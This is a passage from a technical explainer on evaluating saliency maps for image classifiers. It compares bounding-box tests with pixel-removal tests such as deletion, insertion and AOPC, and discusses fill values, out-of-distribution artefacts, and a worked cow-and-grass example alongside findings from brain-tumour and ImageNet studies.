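| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.73 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.07 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.36 ± 0.07 | 0.41 ± 0.07 |
| IROF (higher is better) | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.07 |

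Both box measures improved overall and for every type of tumour. Of the removal measures, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The removal results also varied by tumour type. For meningiomas, consistency training made the insertion score worse (0.96 to 0.90) and the deletion score better (0.69 to 0.41), the reverse of the overall result. Akter and colleagues conclude that faithfulness and agreement with the tumour outline need to be measured separately.

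That conclusion is sound, but the removal scores are weaker evidence of a real conflict than they may seem. The insertion and deletion scores each changed by 0.05, less than the standard deviation between patient groups, and Akter and colleagues draw no statistical conclusions from small differences. It's safer to say that the maps did not consistently improve on the removal tests than that they got both better and worse.

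The box scores may have risen for several reasons, because the extra training changed both the classifier and its maps. The new classifier may rely more on the tumour, with maps that correctly show this. Or it may rely on the same features as before, with maps that happen to overlap the tumour more. In the table of cows and grass, the first change is a move up a row and the second is a move across a column. We can't tell which happened from the box scores alone.

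### Why the tumour type can be predicted without the tumour

A classifier may not need to see the tumour to identify its type in this collection. Wallis and Buvat (2022), in *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, classified tumour type with high accuracy from images that contained no information about the tumour itself. They suggest this was possible because of how radiologists chose the slices. A scan covers the whole head, but the collection contains only selected slices, and the choice of slice depends on where the tumour is.

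Pituitary tumours illustrate how this could work. The pituitary gland lies at the base of the brain, near the midline, so a slice that shows a tumour there also shows the surrounding part of the skull. A classifier could learn that slices through this region are usually labelled "pituitary", and could then give the right label even if someone had painted over the tumour. Gliomas and meningiomas can occur in many more places, so a slice through another region would probably show one of those two.

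The pituitary results of Akter and colleagues are consistent with this. Both versions of the classifier got more than 94% of these slices right, but the map's peak fell on the tumour in only 7.13% of cases with the usual training and 12.67% with consistency training. The relevance mass was 3.21% and 5.11%, respectively. If the classifier uses the surrounding anatomy, a faithful map should get low scores like these.

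But the maps may also be poor. Grad-CAM's map for these images starts from a grid of 12 by 12 cells, which is coarse for a small tumour. The removal scores don't settle the question either. With the usual training, the pituitary deletion score was 0.07 and the insertion score was 0.43, and a low score looks good for deletion but bad for insertion. Both would be low if the probability of "pituitary" fell sharply whenever any substantial part of the image was missing. Removing pixels in a random order would help test this. Akter and colleagues say that their results do not establish whether features outside the tumour contribute to the predictions. Wallis and Buvat showed that such a cue is available in the collection, but showing that a particular classifier uses it requires an experiment on that classifier.

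The study covers one collection, one type of network, one attribution method and one random seed, so the size of the changes may not carry over to other settings. The random crops could be as small as 8% of the image and could leave out the tumour altogether. Akter and colleagues showed examples of consistent maps but did not measure consistency, which the extra training was meant to improve.

### Box images that differ from the training images

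The choice of test images can also distort a box test. Drawing boxes is expensive, so evaluators often use whatever annotated images are available, and these may come from a different source than the training images. The classifier may then rely on different cues than usual. This argument is based on how classifiers work, not on an experiment, but a simple case shows how large the effect could be.

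Suppose the annotated photographs all show cows on beaches. Without grass, the grass classifier's class score falls from 0.95 to 0.35, and everything above the empty-image score of 0.05 comes from the cow. A faithful map therefore has a relevance mass of 100%. The map is correct for these photographs, but an evaluator might wrongly generalise from them and conclude that the classifier relies on cows. On photographs like those it was trained on, it relies mostly on grass.

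The error can also go the other way. If the annotated images contain a cue that is rarer in the images the classifier normally processes, such as one hospital's label in the corner of its X-rays, a faithful map will score lower than usual. Selecting images by object size could have a similar effect, since a classifier may rely more on the background when the object is small.

A basic check is to compare the classifier's accuracy and average class score on the annotated images and on its ordinary test images. A large difference may mean the cues have changed. Similar results are only weak evidence that they haven't, because a classifier can reach the same accuracy using different cues, as the two horse classifiers did. It's better to annotate a random sample, even a small one, of the images people will use the classifier on.

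### When a box score is informative

The main defence of box tests is that users often care about the classifier and the map together. A hospital that buys a program for finding pneumonia wants the program to rely on the diseased part of the lung and the heat map to show this. If the box score is low, the program or the map has probably failed, or the box leaves out evidence a doctor would accept. The score doesn't identify the cause, but any of these gives the hospital a reason to investigate.

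Boxes can also help to evaluate the classifier if there is independent reason to trust the maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues used them this way. For each image, they divided the average positive score per pixel outside the boxes by the average inside:

$$\mu = \frac{\text{mean of } M_i \text{ over positive pixels outside } B}{\text{mean of } M_i \text{ over positive pixels inside } B}$$

A large $\mu$ suggests that the classifier relies on the context. The faithful map of the grass classifier averages 0.30 over the two grass patches and 0.15 over the two cow patches, so $\mu$ is 2. On PASCAL VOC, the ratio was much lower for the deep network than for the Fisher vector classifier in most classes. Exceptions included chairs, dining tables and sofas, which often appear together, so one piece of furniture helps to predict another.

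To evaluate the maps instead, one needs independent evidence that the classifier relies on the object. Swapping backgrounds, as Xiao and colleagues did, is a practical way to get it:

1. Cut the object out along its outline. A box would bring some of the old background with it.
2. Paste it onto backgrounds from other photographs of the same class, and separately onto backgrounds from other classes.
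3. Compare the class scores for the two sets. If they are similar, the classifier doesn't need a matching background.
4. Take the original photograph, remove the object, fill the hole with background and record the class score again. If it collapses, the background alone is not enough.
5. Run the box test on the photographs that pass both checks, and report how many failed.

For the cow classifier, moving the cow to a beach leaves the score at 0.95, and removing the cow reduces it to 0.05. For the grass classifier, the score is 0.35 with the cow on a beach and 0.65 with the cow removed.

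Step 4 is necessary because some classifiers accept either of two cues. If a classifier gives a score of 0.95 whenever it finds a cow or a meadow, moving the cow to a beach doesn't change the score, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the meadow plays no part. Xiao and colleagues filled the hole left by the removed object with a strip of the photograph's own background. They avoided programs that generate a realistic fill because such a program might learn to put an insect on a flower, restoring the object they had removed. With the background strip, networks trained on all of ImageNet got 12–21% right, not far above chance, while those trained on the nine classes got 42–46% right.

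The swaps can produce unusual inputs, such as a cow on a beach, so step 2 needs backgrounds from the same class as a control. They also can't detect a cue that lies within the object's outline, such as a bridle on a horse. If the evaluator suspects a particular cue, it's better to add and remove just that cue, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the watermark. In medical images, moving a tumour into another patient's brain is rarely practical, but the evaluator can hide the tumour and check whether the classifier still predicts its type.

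Another option is to train a classifier that gains little from using the background. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, and its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across five test sets with different backgrounds. It classified only about 15% of images correctly when given the backgrounds alone. In the two examples they show, its saliency maps highlight more of the object than those of the ordinary network. Comparing attribution methods by their box scores is fairer on such a network, although the best method for it may not be the best for an ordinary network. Experimenters can also control the evidence more directly by adding to the images a feature that the classifier must use.

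Once the evaluator has shown that the classifier relies on the object, a low relevance mass or a miss in the pointing game is evidence against the map. A low IoU may not be, since the classifier might use only the cow's head. High scores remain ambiguous, because both attribution methods in the example get 100% on the cow classifier. The random-weights check would distinguish the two methods, since the outlining method would still get 100% on a classifier with random weights.

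## How to run a pixel-removal test

A removal test needs no bounding boxes and works the same way whether the classifier relies on the object or the background. If the saliency map ranks pixels correctly by importance, the class score should fall quickly as the evaluator removes the highest-ranked ones.

### The procedure

For one image and one map, the steps are:

1. Run the classifier on the image and record the class score.
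2. Sort the pixels from the highest map score to the lowest. If the map has one value per colour, reduce the three values to one first.
3. Replace the first batch of pixels, say the top 5%, with a fill value such as black.
4. Run the classifier on the altered image and record the score of the same class, even if another class now scores higher.
5. Replace the next batch and run the classifier again, until none of the original pixels are left.
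6. Plot the recorded scores against the fraction of pixels replaced, and take the area under the curve.
7. Do the same with the pixels in random order, as a trivial control.

The evaluator then averages the areas over many images. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), Samek, Binder and colleagues adapted this procedure for colour photographs from an older one that flipped pixels with only two possible values. Some researchers still call it pixel-flipping, as in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025).

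Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced the deletion and insertion scores. The deletion score is the area from the steps above. For the insertion score, the evaluator starts with an emptied image, restores the highest-ranked pixels first and records the class score as it rises. Let $f$ be the class score, $n$ the number of batches, $I^{\text{del}}_k$ the image after the removal of $k$ batches, and $I^{\text{ins}}_k$ the emptied image after the return of $k$ batches. Then

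$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} f(I^{\text{del}}_k) \qquad \text{Insertion} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} f(I^{\text{ins}}_k)$$

A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

Samek and colleagues measured the area above the curve instead. Their area over the perturbation curve is

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left[ f(I^{\text{del}}_0) - f(I^{\text{del}}_k) \right] \right\rangle$$

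where $L$ is the number of batches removed and the angle brackets stand for an average over images. A higher value is better. If the evaluator removes the whole image, the AOPC is just the starting score minus the deletion score, so the two measures rank maps of the same classifier identically.

### Removing the least relevant pixels first

Samek and colleagues also ran the test in the opposite order, removing the lowest-ranked pixels first. If those pixels are irrelevant, the class score should stay almost unchanged until near the end. The gap between the two curves combines both tests. A good map has a large gap because the score stays high when the least relevant pixels are removed first and falls early when the most relevant pixels are removed first.

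Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, used this gap to compare saliency maps for a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches. On ImageNet, their own method, BiCAM, had a gap of 0.382, and another method, AGCAM, had 0.369. On most-relevant-first removal alone, AGCAM did slightly better because its area was smaller, at 0.161 compared with 0.165 for BiCAM.

Insertion produces the same images as least-relevant-first removal, in reverse order, if both use the same fill value and change one pixel per step. For example, restoring the top ten pixels to an emptied image gives the same picture as removing all the others from the full one. The areas under the two curves are therefore equal, as *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out. Definitions vary, so a paper's formula is worth checking. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026),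 in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, describe deletion as removing the most relevant features first, but their formula removes them last. With a single fill value, that version of deletion adds no information to insertion.

Insertion and deletion test different things when parts of the image can substitute for each other. Suppose a classifier recognises a car from either headlight. One map ranks the headlights first and second, and another ranks one headlight first and the other last. Their insertion scores are equal because the first headlight is enough to raise the class score. In the deletion test, the class score collapses after two steps with the first map but stays high until the end with the second.

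For some classifiers, no ranking is best at every step. Suppose one patch adds a little to the class score by itself, and two others add a lot, but only together. The best single patch to keep is the first, but the best pair is the other two. Møller and colleagues show that if each best set includes the next smaller one, the ranking with the best insertion score contains the best set of every size. This classifier does not meet that condition.

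### The removal scores of the cow example

In the cow example, removal is ideal, because a missing patch simply stops contributing. These are the class scores after each step:

| Patches removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A, deletion | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
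| Map B, deletion | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Map A, insertion | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Map B, insertion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.42 |

Map A, the faithful one, scores better on both measures. A random order would average 0.50 on both, so Map B does worse than chance. Map B did better in the box tests. Map A does badly in a box test and well in a removal test because it correctly shows that the classifier relies on grass. Petsiuk and colleagues argued for removal tests on these grounds, and one of their examples was a system that uses grass to detect cows.

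Map B's score depends heavily on how the evaluator breaks the tie among its seven zero patches. Its deletion score is 0.58 with the grass patches last among the seven, but would be 0.28 with them first and 0.45 on average with a random order. Ties are common because Grad-CAM and some other methods set all negative scores to zero. Software that breaks ties by position, for example from the top left corner, favours some images over others, so a random order is safer.

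Each map's deletion and insertion scores add up to 1.00 here because the patches contribute independently. In a real classifier the patches usually interact, so the evaluator needs to measure both scores.

### Settings in current use

Researchers still treat these tests as standard. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, call deletion and insertion widely used, and Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, report competitive results on both for their new method. Others apply them with different settings, including *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a variant of Integrated Gradients, and *Saliency-R1* (2026), which tests a model that answers in text about images:

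| Study | Batches | Fill value |
|---|---|---|
| Samek and colleagues | 9 by 9 pixels, first 15.7% of the image | random colours |
| Petsiuk and colleagues | fixed number of pixels, whole image | zero for deletion, blur for insertion |
| Su and Luo | 196 patches, one at a time | zero |
| *FRInGe* | pixels in ranked order | blur for both |
| *Saliency-R1* | pixels, with results at 5%, 15% and 30% | blank canvas |
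| Poolpol and colleagues | patches, in steps of 5% | four fills compared |

Deletion scores from two papers are therefore rarely comparable.

Møller et al. and Schinagl et al. train networks to produce maps with good deletion or insertion scores. High scores are weak evidence for such a method, because the networks were trained to achieve them. Møller et al. also ran other tests, including the random-weights check, which their maps passed.

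### Choosing the batches

The map's resolution is a good guide to how many pixels to remove at once. Grad-CAM's 14 by 14 grid has only 196 scores, so when it is enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, most of the fine ordering among the 50,176 pixels comes from the enlargement. Removing patches suits this kind of map, and also vision transformers. Removing single pixels is fairer to a gradient map, whose high scores may be scattered, but Petsiuk and colleagues warn that masking pixels independently can change the class score sharply even when the image hardly changes.

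Removing one pixel at a time takes more than 50,000 runs of the classifier for each image. Steps of 5% take far fewer, and they give the area to within a twentieth of the total drop in the class score if the score never rises along the way. With large steps, the result also depends on how the area is computed. Map A's deletion score is 0.21 if evaluators average all ten values, 0.13 if they leave out the unaltered image, as in the formula of Schinagl and colleagues, and 0.18 if they join the points with straight lines.

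The evaluator can also stop early, as Samek and colleagues did because the order of irrelevant pixels usually doesn't matter. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favors deletion over insertion because deletion starts from the real image, while insertion starts from an arbitrary one, in this case plain black. This argument is strongest for the first few steps, since a deletion test run to the end finishes with the same black image. The paper also finds that sharply focused maps tend to do well on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion.

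The stopping point can change which method scores better. In the breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues, Grad-CAM tied with Gradient Attention Rollout, a method that traces how a transformer passes information between patches, when the test removed the whole image (0.336 each). Over the first 30%, Grad-CAM did slightly worse (0.117 against 0.110), but the confidence intervals overlap, so neither method was clearly better. Publishing the whole curve helps. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), Integrated Gradients had by far the steepest fall at first but then levelled off, which a single figure for the area under the curve would hide.

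### Choosing the class score

Petsiuk and colleagues recorded the probability of the predicted class. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so results for different images are on the same scale, and it's usually the number that users see. But it can stay near 1 while the evidence disappears. With two classes and logits of 10 and 0, the probability of the first class is 99.995%. If removing some pixels halves the first logit to 5, the probability is still 99.3%. The logit reflects this loss, but it has no fixed range, so images with large logits can dominate the average.

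The map and the curve should be computed for the same class. Samek and colleagues, Petsiuk and colleagues (for ImageNet) and Schinagl and colleagues (by default) all use the class that the classifier predicts. With this choice, the map explains the decision the classifier made, and the test requires no labels. Using the true class can be misleading when the classifier is wrong. If the true class starts with a probability of 0.02, the deletion score will probably be close to zero for any map, which looks like an excellent result. In either case, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, specify that the class must stay fixed while the input changes.

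Normalising the curves prevents images with high starting scores from dominating the average. *Saliency-R1* rescales its scores using the blank image and the original as the two reference points. This also removes differences in the classifier's output for a blank image. But if the original and the blank image have nearly the same score, rescaling magnifies tiny changes, so the evaluator should exclude such images and report how many.

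Comparing scores across classifiers is risky even with normalised curves. The best possible deletion score is 0.21 for the grass classifier but 0.18 for the cow classifier, which relies only on the head and body, so even perfect maps of the two would score differently. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) uses small artificial models to show that a classifier's inner workings affect the highest and lowest AOPC that any map can reach. It proposes a normalised measure to correct for this, though calculating it takes a lot of computation.

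In the original RISE paper, Petsiuk and colleagues said that the scores were better for ResNet-50 than for VGG16, an older network, because ResNet-50 is the better classifier. RISE's insertion score was higher for ResNet-50 (0.727 to 0.666), but its deletion score was worse (0.108 to 0.098). The deletion scores of the other three methods they compared were also worse for ResNet-50.

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) recommends including two reference orders for removing pixels, a random one and the best one that a brute-force search can find. A map's score is easier to interpret when the reader can compare it with both. The random order takes little compute and can reveal problems. On one of the three photograph collections that Samek and colleagues used, for example, gradient maps did worse than random.

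### Choosing the fill value

Any choice of fill for the removed pixels can affect the classifier's output. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant value because a good classifier can often guess the details of a small blurred region from its surroundings. For insertion, they started from a blurred image because an oval patch of pixels restored to a plain canvas has sharp edges and might look like a balloon. Blurring reduces this problem, and all the methods also got higher insertion scores with it.

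A description of the test needs to give the strength of any blur and explain what "zero" means. *FRInGe*, for example, averages over a window about a tenth of the image's shorter side, or 23 pixels for an image 224 pixels across. Zero means black for raw pixel values, but the average colour if the software has already subtracted the average from every image.

Samek and colleagues compared four fills on photographs of scenes by measuring the gap between the curves for the two removal orders. Blur and the average colour removed too little information, so the most-relevant-first curve fell slowly. The other two fills, both random colours, produced much larger gaps. The researchers tested only maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, so another fill might have produced the largest gap with maps from a different method.

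Poolpol and colleagues tested several methods with each of four fills. Their black and white lay outside the range of brightness in the test scans. Attention masking makes the transformer ignore a patch altogether, so it involves no replacement pixels. These are some of the deletion scores, where lower is better:

| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
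|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

With a black fill, HiResCAM does no better than a random order and even the best methods do only slightly better, but with attention masking all three are well ahead of random. The order of the top two methods also changes with the fill, though the differences between them are small compared with the confidence intervals. Poolpol and colleagues think the methods score so similarly with black because it creates out-of-distribution inputs. An evaluator who can't justify one fill should report results for at least two.

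### Only the ranking counts

A removal test uses the map only to rank the pixels, so it ignores how much their values differ. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) demonstrated this in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*. They took a Score-CAM map of a bird, multiplied all its values by a constant and applied softmax. Larger constants concentrated the map on a smaller area without changing the order of the pixels. The maps looked very different but had identical deletion and insertion scores.

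The same thing can happen to Map A. Suppose we change its scores to 0.14 for the first grass patch, 0.13 for the head, 0.12 for the body, 0.11 for the second grass patch and 0.10 for each of the other five. According to the new map, the first grass patch matters only slightly more than a patch that adds nothing. The map's deletion score is still a perfect 0.21.

Gomez and colleagues proposed three additional measures. Sparsity shows how concentrated a map is. After rescaling the map so that its scores run from 0 to 1, the evaluator divides the maximum by the mean:

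$$\text{Sparsity} = \frac{M_{\max}}{M_{\text{mean}}}$$

Sparsity doesn't involve the classifier, so it can't measure faithfulness. Map A has a sparsity of 5.0 and Map B has 5.4, although only Map A is right. Gomez and colleagues intended sparsity to complement the other measures, reasoning that people may find a focused map easier to understand.

The other two measures concern calibration. Gomez and colleagues call a map perfectly calibrated if a region with twice the score of another has twice the effect on the class score. To test this, they remove one region at a time and calculate the linear correlation between each region's map score $s_k$ and the drop $d_k$ that its removal causes:

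$$\text{Deletion Correlation} = \text{corr}(s_k, d_k)$$

Insertion Correlation applies the same calculation to the rises in the model's score as regions are restored to a blurred image. Map A has a Deletion Correlation of 1, and Map B has 0.20.

Correlation is a looser requirement than their definition of calibration, because it ignores any constant added to the map. Adding 0.1 to every patch of Map A would change the ratios between patches but leave the correlation at 1. The nearly flat version of Map A above still has a correlation of 0.93.

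They applied all five measures to a ResNet-50 trained on photographs of birds. To compute the deletion and insertion scores, they divided each curve by its maximum. These are the results for five methods, of which Grad-CAM++ and Ablation-CAM are variants of Grad-CAM:

| Method | Deletion score | Deletion Correlation | Insertion score | Insertion Correlation | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.0161 | 0.35 | 0.21 | −0.07 | 6.73 |
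| Score-CAM | 0.0207 | 0.32 | 0.27 | −0.05 | 5.96 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.0215 | 0.36 | 0.26 | −0.04 | 8.54 |
| RISE | 0.0279 | 0.57 | 0.18 | −0.11 | 6.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.0286 | 0.35 | 0.16 | −0.12 | 5.28 |

Grad-CAM++ has the best deletion score, Score-CAM the best insertion score and RISE the best Deletion Correlation. RISE is well ahead on Deletion Correlation despite a poor deletion score, so the sizes of its saliency values seem to contain information that its ranking of pixels doesn't.

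The Insertion Correlations are all close to zero, which Gomez and colleagues compare to random scores. They don't take this as proof that the maps are bad, since the methods weren't designed for calibration. The correlations may also be low because the classifier recognises the bird only once most of the image is sharp, as the low insertion scores suggest. The largest rises in the class score would then come late, when the regions being restored have low map scores.

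Gomez and colleagues also tested networks that produce attention maps as part of their own computation. Some of these networks produce several maps for each image, but the measures work on only one, so the researchers used the most important map, which leaves out part of the network's reasoning. The researchers do not establish whether sparsity or calibration helps people, and they cite user studies in which saliency maps had little effect on how well people understood a model.

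### Unfamiliar images

Gomez and colleagues' other objection is that removal tests run the classifier on images unlike any it saw in training. Training may crop, flip or recolour photographs, but it doesn't usually black out parts of them. Gomez and colleagues recorded the network's internal representations of 100 bird photographs at successive stages of the deletion and insertion tests. They used UMAP, a program that draws similar representations close together, to plot these alongside the representations of 500 unaltered test images. With 40% of the image masked, the representations were already far from those of the unaltered images. The representations of blurred images also moved away, but apparently less far.

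The plot makes it harder to assume that a falling class score reflects only the loss of evidence. Deletion and Insertion Correlation use the same altered images, so they have the same problem. But the plot doesn't prove that the scores are wrong. Removing the bird from a photograph should change its representation, even if the network handles both versions sensibly. UMAP also distorts distances, so it gives only a rough idea of how unusual an image is. Gomez and colleagues suggest changing the tests so that some recognisable object always remains in the image, since most classifiers assume that there is one.

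## How out-of-distribution inputs distort removal scores

When removing pixels lowers the class score, the classifier may have lost evidence it was using, or it may be reacting to an image unlike those it was trained on. In a removal test, either effect makes the removed pixels look important. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) added a random order of pixels to a comparison of methods such as Grad-CAM to expose this problem, and it attributes the fall in score to both causes. Gomez and colleagues plotted shifted representations that make the second cause plausible but don't show how much it contributes.

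The cow example left out the second cause. Suppose now that the evaluator paints patches black, and that each black patch, whatever it covers, halves what the remaining patches add to the class score. Blackening one of the five patches that contribute nothing now lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.50. The deletion scores become:

| Order of removal | Ideal removal | Each black patch also halves the rest |
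|---|---|---|
| Map A (faithful) | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Map B (plausible) | 0.58 | 0.20 |

Map A still does best, but its lead over a random order has shrunk from 0.29 to 0.04. Map B, which was worse than chance, is now slightly better than chance. It ranks the head and body first, and they matter more than two average patches. By the time the evaluator reaches the grass, the black patches have already pushed the score almost to its minimum, so the map's worst mistake barely affects the result.

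A real classifier's reaction varies with the fill value and the shape of the removed region, and it benefits some attribution methods more than others.

### The fill as evidence

A neutral fill would not favor any class, so a classifier with 1,000 classes should give each a probability of about 0.1% when the whole image is filled. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested eight fills on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and the model confidently predicted some class for most of them. A plain or noisy square looks empty to a person, but the classifier has no class for empty images and can only choose among the classes it was trained on.

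The classifier's prediction on the filled image affects both deletion and insertion, because that image is the last step of deletion and the first step of insertion. Suppose a classifier gives a black square a 30% probability of being a jigsaw puzzle. The deletion curve for a photograph of a jigsaw puzzle then ends at 0.30 even with a perfect map. When insertion starts from the same black square for a photograph of a cow, the restored pixels must outweigh the evidence for a jigsaw puzzle before the probability of "cow" can rise.

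Partly filled images have the same problem. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) divided each of 10,000 ImageNet test images into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out the patches one after another. On the unaltered images, a ResNet-50's predictions were spread roughly evenly over the classes. When half of each image was blacked out at random, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The model classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black.

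The network often changed its prediction even when Jain and colleagues removed the least salient patches first. They took the order from a gradient map, which may itself be wrong, so those patches may have been relevant. The network's mistakes are better evidence that the removal itself distorted its predictions. Mistaking a flatworm for a crossword, for example, suggests that the network was responding to the grid of black squares rather than to anything in the photograph. Once a quarter of the image was black, its wrong answers had little to do with the original subject.

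Other fills didn't solve the problem. The average colour, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel all gave similar results. Blur reduced the bias, but a person could still roughly recognise many of the fully blurred images, so it left some of the evidence in place. Very large patches also reduced the bias. The bias appeared in four other convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, as ResNet-50 does.

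Jain and colleagues tested how this affects removal scores by removing the top-ranked patches from the ResNet-50's inputs and counting how many predictions changed. They ranked the patches using four sets of maps: LIME maps of that network, of a second ResNet-50 trained from a different random start, and of a vision transformer, plus random maps. Removing the patches changed predictions at about the same rate for all four sets, so the test could not distinguish an explanation of the network from a random map.

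The test may not be the only problem, because LIME also works by blacking out patches, so its maps may have been poor too. When Jain and colleagues computed LIME maps for the ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours, the top patches agreed between colours barely more than random choices would. But masks they optimised directly to lower the class score with a black fill also did no better than random. If even these masks have no advantage, the black patches must cause most of the drop in the score almost regardless of where they are.

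### Dropping patches from a vision transformer

Jain and colleagues propose avoiding the fill, which is possible with a vision transformer. The network first turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that includes a code for the patch's position. Its later layers use attention, which can process any number of tokens. The evaluator can therefore remove a patch by deleting its token and leaving the others unchanged, including their position codes.

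In the same experiments, a vision transformer with dropped tokens kept its predictions spread evenly over the classes and usually kept its original answer, even with large parts of the image missing. When its answer did change, the new class was usually related to the old one. The removal test also worked better, ranking the maps in the order one would expect if it measured faithfulness. The transformer's own LIME maps changed its predictions fastest, those of the identical network with a different random start came second, and the ResNet-50's maps and the random maps had little effect.

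Some of the improvement comes from the type of network. When Jain and colleagues blacked out image patches, the transformer was much less biased than the ResNet-50, although dropping tokens reduced the bias further. The transformer had been trained only on complete sets of tokens. To check whether this mattered, they trained another transformer with half of the patches missing, and it behaved much like the original.

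The remedy can't help evaluate a map of a convolutional network, because replacing the network would change what the map explains. It also removes only whole patches, so if a region covers part of a patch, the evaluator must drop more than intended. Because the remaining tokens keep their position codes, the network still has information about the shape of the removed area.

### Artefacts from the shape of the removed region

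The boundary between original and filled pixels is a new feature of the image, and it can change the output by itself. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, ran into this while developing an attribution method. They searched for the smallest deletion that makes the class score collapse. Let $m$ be a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 deletes it, and let $\Phi(I;m)$ be the image after the deletion. The best mask is

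$$m^* = \arg\min_m \; \lambda \sum_i (1 - m_i) + f(\Phi(I;m))$$

where $f$ is the class score and $\lambda$ sets the price of each deleted pixel. The search should find the pixels with the most evidence, since deleting them lowers the score at the smallest price.

The masks often fooled GoogleNet, the network under study, without showing what it had used to recognise the original images. In a photograph of a cup, the mask drew intricate swirls along the rim. In another photograph, it left a pole in place and added sharp artificial marks to the sky. Fong and Vedaldi found that replacing pixels with a constant colour or noise causes more of these artefacts than blurring them, because it allows sharp contrasts.

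To prevent the search from exploiting such details, they learned the mask on a coarse grid of 28 by 28 cells before enlarging it, penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring cells, and shifted the mask randomly by a few pixels during the search. To check the results, they simplified the masks into plain regions and applied them to 5,000 images using a constant colour, noise and blur. The class score fell quickly with all three, although the search had used only blur. This is evidence that the masks marked regions that matter, but masks of the same size in random places would be a useful control. Because of the smoothing, the method did not produce useful maps for very small objects.

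The saliency map determines the shapes that a removal test cuts out, although the test doesn't search for harmful ones. Removing the highest-scoring pixels leaves specks across the photograph if those pixels are scattered, or a single hole if they are clustered. The specks may lower the class score more than the hole, even if they cover less evidence. This may explain why the curve for Integrated Gradients in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* fell steeply and then levelled off. The review links this pattern to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that mislead a network. Occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation did not have this problem. The pattern appeared even though the test filled in removed pixels with simple inpainting meant to avoid visible marks, so a smooth fill doesn't guarantee that the artefacts disappear.

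### Why the best map depends on the fill

The choice of fill can change which map is best even if the classifier has no strange reactions at all. Consider a score that is a weighted sum of the pixels. If $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$, $w_i$ its weight and $b_i$ the fill value, replacing the pixel lowers the score by

$$w_i (x_i - b_i)$$

In a deletion test, the first pixel removed affects every later step, so the best order starts with the pixel whose replacement lowers the score most. That order depends on $b_i$.

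Two pixels are enough to show this. Let the score be $f = 2x_1 + 3x_2$, with $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The original score is 2.7. The table gives the fall in the score for each pixel and the deletion score for both possible orders:

| Fill | Fall, pixel 1 | Fall, pixel 2 | Deletion score, pixel 1 first | Deletion score, pixel 2 first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.40 | 1.30 |
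| Grey (0.5) | 0.2 | 0 | 2.57 | 2.63 |
| White (1) | −0.8 | −1.5 | 3.73 | 3.97 |

When black replaces the removed pixels, the best map ranks pixel 2 first. With grey, replacing pixel 2 has no effect because it is already grey, so the best map ranks pixel 1 first. With white, replacing either pixel raises the score, and the best map ranks pixel 1 first because replacing it raises the score less.

An attribution method that replaces pixels with a fill colour has an advantage when the removal test uses the same colour. Occlusion with a black patch gives each pixel the score $w_i x_i$, so it ranks pixel 2 first and scores best when the test fills with black. Occlusion with a grey patch gives $w_i(x_i - 0.5)$ and scores best when the test fills with grey. Both maps are correct, since each shows what would happen if a pixel were changed to the colour of the patch.

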